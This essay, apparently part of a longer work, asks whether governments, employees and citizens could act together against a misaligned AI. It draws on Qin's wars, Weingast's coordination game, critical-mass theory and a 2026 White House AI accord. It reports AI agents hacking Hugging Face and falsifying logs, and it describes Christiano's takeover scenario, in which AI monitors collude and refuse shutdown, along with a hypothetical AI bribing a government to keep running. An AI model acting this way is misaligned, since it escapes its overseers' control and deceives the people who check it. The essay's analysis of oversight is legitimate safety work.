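Governments have often faced a power that was trying to divide them. In the third century BC, China consisted mainly of seven large states that had been at war for generations. One of them, Qin, conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BC. The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui, in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), credits its success to reforms that let it tax and conscript its population heavily and to a strategy of keeping its rivals divided.

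The traditional accounts, which the historian Sima Qian compiled a century or more after the wars, include nearly every method discussed here. In 313 BC a Qin minister promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is a few hundred metres) if he broke off an alliance with the state of Qi. After the king did so, the minister told Chu's envoy that he had offered only six. Chu went to war over the insult and lost badly. In 247 BC a prince of the state of Wei led an alliance of five states that defeated Qin's army. Qin then paid people to spread rumours that the prince wanted the throne, and the king of Wei took away his command.

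Qi was the farthest of the six states from Qin. Its chief minister accepted Qin's gold and advised the king not to help the other five. Qi stayed out of the war while Qin conquered them, and surrendered in 221 BC, when none of them was left to help it.

Qin's rivals were few, had good reason to understand the danger, and could send envoys to one another. They were an intermediate group in Olson's sense, and they cooperated several times before failing. Each state could save its own strength by letting its neighbours do the fighting, so a bribe only had to add a little to that temptation. Qin's broken promise to Chu suggests that a briber does not need a good reputation, since other states kept making deals with Qin for another ninety years.

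The parallel has limits. No single state could stop Qin at once, so the wars show what happens when several members must act, but they don't cover the case where any one member could succeed alone. Qin was also a neighbour with an ordinary army, and a state that lost to it could expect its people to survive under a new ruler, which made surrender more attractive than it should be to a government that feared extinction. The most colourful stories may also have been embellished.

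One conquest cannot show how often small groups of states fail to unite. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues tested the theory that states tend to combine against any power that threatens to dominate them. Scholars had based the theory mostly on modern Europe, where alliances defeated Louis XIV and Napoleon. In case studies of eight international systems covering more than two thousand years, Wohlforth and his colleagues found no general tendency towards balance, and domination by one power was a common outcome.

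This is better evidence than the story of Qin alone, though the two aren't fully independent, since Hui co-wrote the study. It counts against any assumption that a few governments would unite against a misaligned AI simply because they all had reason to. But these cases don't compare a few states with a mass of ordinary people, who might have resisted better. The attackers were also other states, and some of the bystanders could reasonably expect to live with their victory.

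## Whether the few can act without the many

Qi's chief minister took Qin's gold, and nobody in Qi removed him for it. Similarly, a government could stand aside for a misaligned AI only if its own people let it do so. Even if a few holders could stop the AI, they might do so only if other people carried out their orders, pressured them, or punished them for failing. There could be enough of these people to bring back the free riding that a small group of holders seemed to avoid.

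### The people inside a holder

The AI Kill Switch Act would let one Secretary order a shutdown, but other people would have to carry it out. Officials would draft the order, lawyers would check it, an executive would pass it on and engineers would stop the machines. Suppose five people must act in turn, and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so without refusing or stalling. The order would succeed only about 77% of the time. If each person had a deputy with the same independent chance of acting, it would succeed about 99% of the time.

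Warnings can be delayed as easily as orders. The campaign group ControlAI points out in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who noticed a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. It proposes regular drills, such as switching off all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. A drill would show who in the chain fails to act, but five minutes is too short to tell whether a country could manage without AI for a month.

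Employees can also stop their leaders from making a secret deal to leave a misaligned AI running. Suppose 20 employees knew of such a deal. If each had an independent 10% chance of telling a journalist, the secret would come out 88% of the time. If only three knew, the figure would be 27%. One leak is enough, so each employee may hope that somebody else will take the risk, which would lower both figures. A company that replaced its staff with AI would also have fewer people who could leak.

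OpenAI's staff have had mixed success in influencing the company. In 2017 it dropped its plan to play world powers against each other after some employees threatened to quit. But in September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). People inside the company had apparently been worried long before its monitoring caught the July attack on Hugging Face. A threat to quit was harder for executives to ignore than a warning, which they could dismiss without immediate consequences.

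### Letters from AI companies' staff

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

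A researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous model can be replaced, and a company that pauses alone can be overtaken. Signing a letter avoids both risks, and the executives' names probably made it safer for junior staff to add theirs. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. The company accepted that the world might one day need to slow AI development and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

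The employees therefore got their companies' public support quickly, but the White House accord that followed in September included no way to slow anything down. The letter is also weak evidence that its signers would refuse to work on a dangerous system, because they asked the government to act and none of them had to give up a salary.

Earlier in the year, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not allow the military to use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that Google and OpenAI were negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The government was dividing the holders by penalising one company and giving its rivals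 a chance to profit. A misaligned AI could do the same. Employees of rival companies may find it easier to stand together than their employers do, because they gain little from a competitor's loss.

### Citizens and a government that sells out

A determined government can dismiss officials who object, leaving only the public to punish it. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast asked why rulers ever respect limits on their power, and modeled the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler chooses whether to violate the rights of two groups, and each group then chooses whether to accept this or challenge it, without knowing the other's choice. The ruler needs the support of only one group, and so falls only if both challenge.

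Suppose each group starts with 8, a violation takes 3 from its victim, and a group that challenges the ruler loses 1 whether or not the challenge succeeds. If both groups challenge, the ruler falls and each victim gets back the 3 taken from it.

| What the ruler does | Both groups accept | Only A challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 3 from each group | A has 5, B has 5 | A has 4, B has 5 | A has 7, B has 7 |
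| Takes 3 from A, gives 1 to B | A has 5, B has 9 | A has 4, B has 9 | A has 7, B has 7 |

If the ruler robs both groups, each does better by challenging if it expects the other to. If the ruler shares the gains with B, B has 9 if it accepts and at most 8 if it challenges, so it accepts. A knows this and accepts too, since challenging alone would leave it with 4. The ruler keeps 2 and stays in power.

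B may still defend A if it expects to need A's help later. Suppose the ruler is equally likely to rob either group in each future round. Without mutual defence, each group averages 7 per round. If each could count on the other's help, the ruler would not dare to rob either, and both would keep 8. Joining A's challenge would give B 7 instead of 9 now, but 1 more in every later round, so joining is worthwhile if B expects more than two further rounds.

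Weingast's main historical example is England in the 1680s. The Tories tolerated the Crown's attacks on their Whig opponents until James II turned on them too. The two parties then joined to remove him, and the Declaration of Rights set out what later monarchs must not do. Weingast thought such documents useful because groups with different interests often disagree about what counts as a violation. A written limit lets them see at the same moment that a ruler has crossed it.

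Suppose an AI gives a government a better chip design in return for leaving one data centre running. The government spends part of the gains on tax cuts or on factories in regions that support it. The visible harm falls on workers who lose their jobs, and they protest. People in the favoured regions are doing well and don't join them, so the protest fails and the government has no reason to end the deal.

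The AI's survival would endanger the favoured regions too. If they understood this, they would face the situation in the first row of the table, where both groups lose and both would challenge if each trusted the other. The government and the AI therefore both have a motive to keep the danger in doubt. The promise of help in later rounds is also weaker, because an AI that keeps growing stronger may leave no later round in which a joint challenge could work. A law against any deal with an AI, passed before one was offered, would give people with different interests a clear limit to defend.

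Weingast treats each group as a single player, but a group of voters has its own free-rider problem. Suppose that proper oversight of the government's dealings with AI would be worth $100,000 to each voter, and that one voter's vigilance had a one-in-ten-million chance of bringing it about. The voter's expected gain from being vigilant would be one cent, too little to justify an evening spent reading about data centres.

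Watching a government takes far fewer people than punishing it, however. One journalist or inspector can discover a secret deal on everyone's behalf, and voters who learn of it can respond by voting, which takes little effort and which many do anyway. This depends on the watchers being independent. In the United States, the government's AI safety centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). A centre that answers to the White House would be poorly placed to expose a deal the White House had made.

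### When AI systems watch one another

A holder that wants to act may no longer be able to. Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, described how this could happen in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). He imagined a world in which AI systems design and run factories and data centres, write most code, make most financial trades and would fight any war. They would work faster than people and know far more about their domains. People would have little time to study how an AI reached its decisions, so they would increasingly judge it by results. AI systems would also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and even ordinary law enforcement.

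Even in Christiano's optimistic futures, AI systems would at some point be able to take over if they all acted together, but they wouldn't want to. He thought a single misbehaving AI would matter little, because the others would report or stop it, but he feared that many systems might go wrong in the same way at the same time.

He compared the result to a human revolt or coup. Each AI behaves while it expects the others to oppose a takeover, but it may join once it expects them to join. An AI that would gain 10 from a successful takeover and lose 30 from a failed one would join only if it thought success more than 75% likely, but each new participant would raise that estimate for the rest. A war could also raise it by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems. This resembles Weingast's game, with people as the ruler and AI systems as the citizens.

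A government in this position could still order a shutdown, but AI systems would have to carry it out. Each of the five people in the earlier chain might have a deputy who decided independently, but five AI systems that shared a flaw would all refuse, and so would their deputies.

Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put their likelihood at "tens of percent". He thought experiments would probably reveal the problem clearly beforehand if it was real, but he worried about how developers would respond. If an AI disabled a server and its developers trained it not to, it might learn to behave well, or to misbehave only when nobody could correct it. His list of ways an AI might corrupt its own evaluation included false logs that hide its errors, and some of OpenAI's agents altered such records in July 2026.

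AI companies already rely on automated monitoring, as OpenAI did during the Hugging Face attack. Power and water companies' dependence on AI is harder to judge. In 2018, Google let an AI system control the cooling in some of its data centres, but operators could take back control at any time and return to ordinary rules. Christiano's scenario becomes dangerous when no such fallback remains.

The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable and Mythos offers a little evidence. Organisations that run critical infrastructure managed without Mythos for two weeks, but it had been out for only three days before the withdrawal order, and Anthropic's older models were still running. Losing every AI system at once would be much harder to manage.

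In 2023 Christiano thought people would probably be all right if every deep-learning system turned against them at once. That outcome becomes less likely as operators give up manual controls and the staff who know how to use them. An operator that kept both could still be hacked from outside by a misaligned AI, but would have a better chance of recovering.

### A few people who do more than their share

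These arguments suggest that the few holders depend on many other people, but not that millions must take part. Oliver and Marwell accepted Olson's view that collective action almost never consists of tiny contributions from millions of isolated people. They argued that it usually starts with a "critical mass" of people who care unusually strongly and have unusually large amounts of time or money to give.

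They imagined computer users chipping in for a $125 software package that everyone could use. If each user would give $5, 25 people must contribute, however many users there are. If the average is still $5 but a few users would give much more, the 15 most generous of 100 users could cover the cost. Among 1,000 users it would take nine, and among 10,000 only seven, six of whom would pay between $18 and $22 each. The larger group needs fewer contributors because it is more likely to include very generous people. If willingness to pay varies less, the number falls only from 20 to 16.

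*A Theory of the Critical Mass*, by Oliver, Marwell and Ruy Teixeira, describes two ways a critical mass can work. Sometimes a few people provide the good for everyone else, as a journalist might by exposing a government's deal with an AI. At other times they do the work of starting a campaign that many others then join. A union might do this by organising a strike against working for an AI, but the strike would still need many people to take part.

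Free riders need not hurt a campaign that only has to persuade a government. Oliver and Marwell noted that polls showing many inactive supporters tend to help a cause. A politician who reads that most voters fear a misaligned AI may respond even if hardly any of them have marched. Some public goods hardly need a campaign. When the power fails, somebody nearly always reports it, even though many people leave the call to others.

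The members of a critical mass have to be able to find one another. Oliver and Marwell doubted that ten people willing to spend six months on a campaign to freeze nuclear weapons would ever meet if friendships formed at random across a city. Employees of AI companies have an advantage because many of them already know each other. But an AI that could read their messages might identify them too, and if a movement depends on seven organisers, they are easier to bribe or frighten than thousands would be.

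### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a recent case of a few companies acting on a danger that worried many people. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, Basu reported.

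Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, seems to have done much of the work. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that he pitched the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and then drafted the text. In *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), a source says Zuckerberg began thinking about it at that dinner, only a week before the signing. This fits Oliver and Marwell's account, in which one well-connected person does far more than an equal share. Doing so much of the work also gave him a large say in what the group got.

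The prospect of regulation probably influenced the companies most. Early in September Zuckerberg reportedly phoned Trump about a proposed AI regulator, and Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, noted that every binding review Washington had proposed had later become voluntary. The White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Signing a voluntary pledge could have looked like an easy way to avoid a stricter rule.

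Public opinion probably mattered too, though less directly. The accord followed what Basu called the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, and Zuckerberg spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence. The companies' staff seem to have had less influence on the terms, since the accord omits the tools for slowing down that they requested in July. Amodei, who signed their letter, called the accord only "a start". Rivalry may have made a joint pledge more attractive, because each company could accept new burdens knowing that five others had promised to do the same.

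Amazon and Microsoft attended but did not sign, and Oracle did not sign either. All three are among the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, so the accord covers the leading developers much better than the owners of computing power.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met a White House task force. They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and to aim for a first review by an independent committee of each board. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents accessed systems in unexpected ways in July,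 so working controls could help a company notice a dangerous AI sooner.

None of the deadlines had arrived by December 6, so nobody could yet say whether the companies would meet them. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026) and no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

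Trump compared the accord to a constitution. In Weingast's model, a constitution restrains a ruler only if enough people will act together when the ruler breaks it. The December dates make a breach easier to see, since a company will either have hired an auditor by the end of the year or not. A reporter could find that out with a few phone calls, but the company would suffer for the breach only if Congress, its customers or its employees responded.
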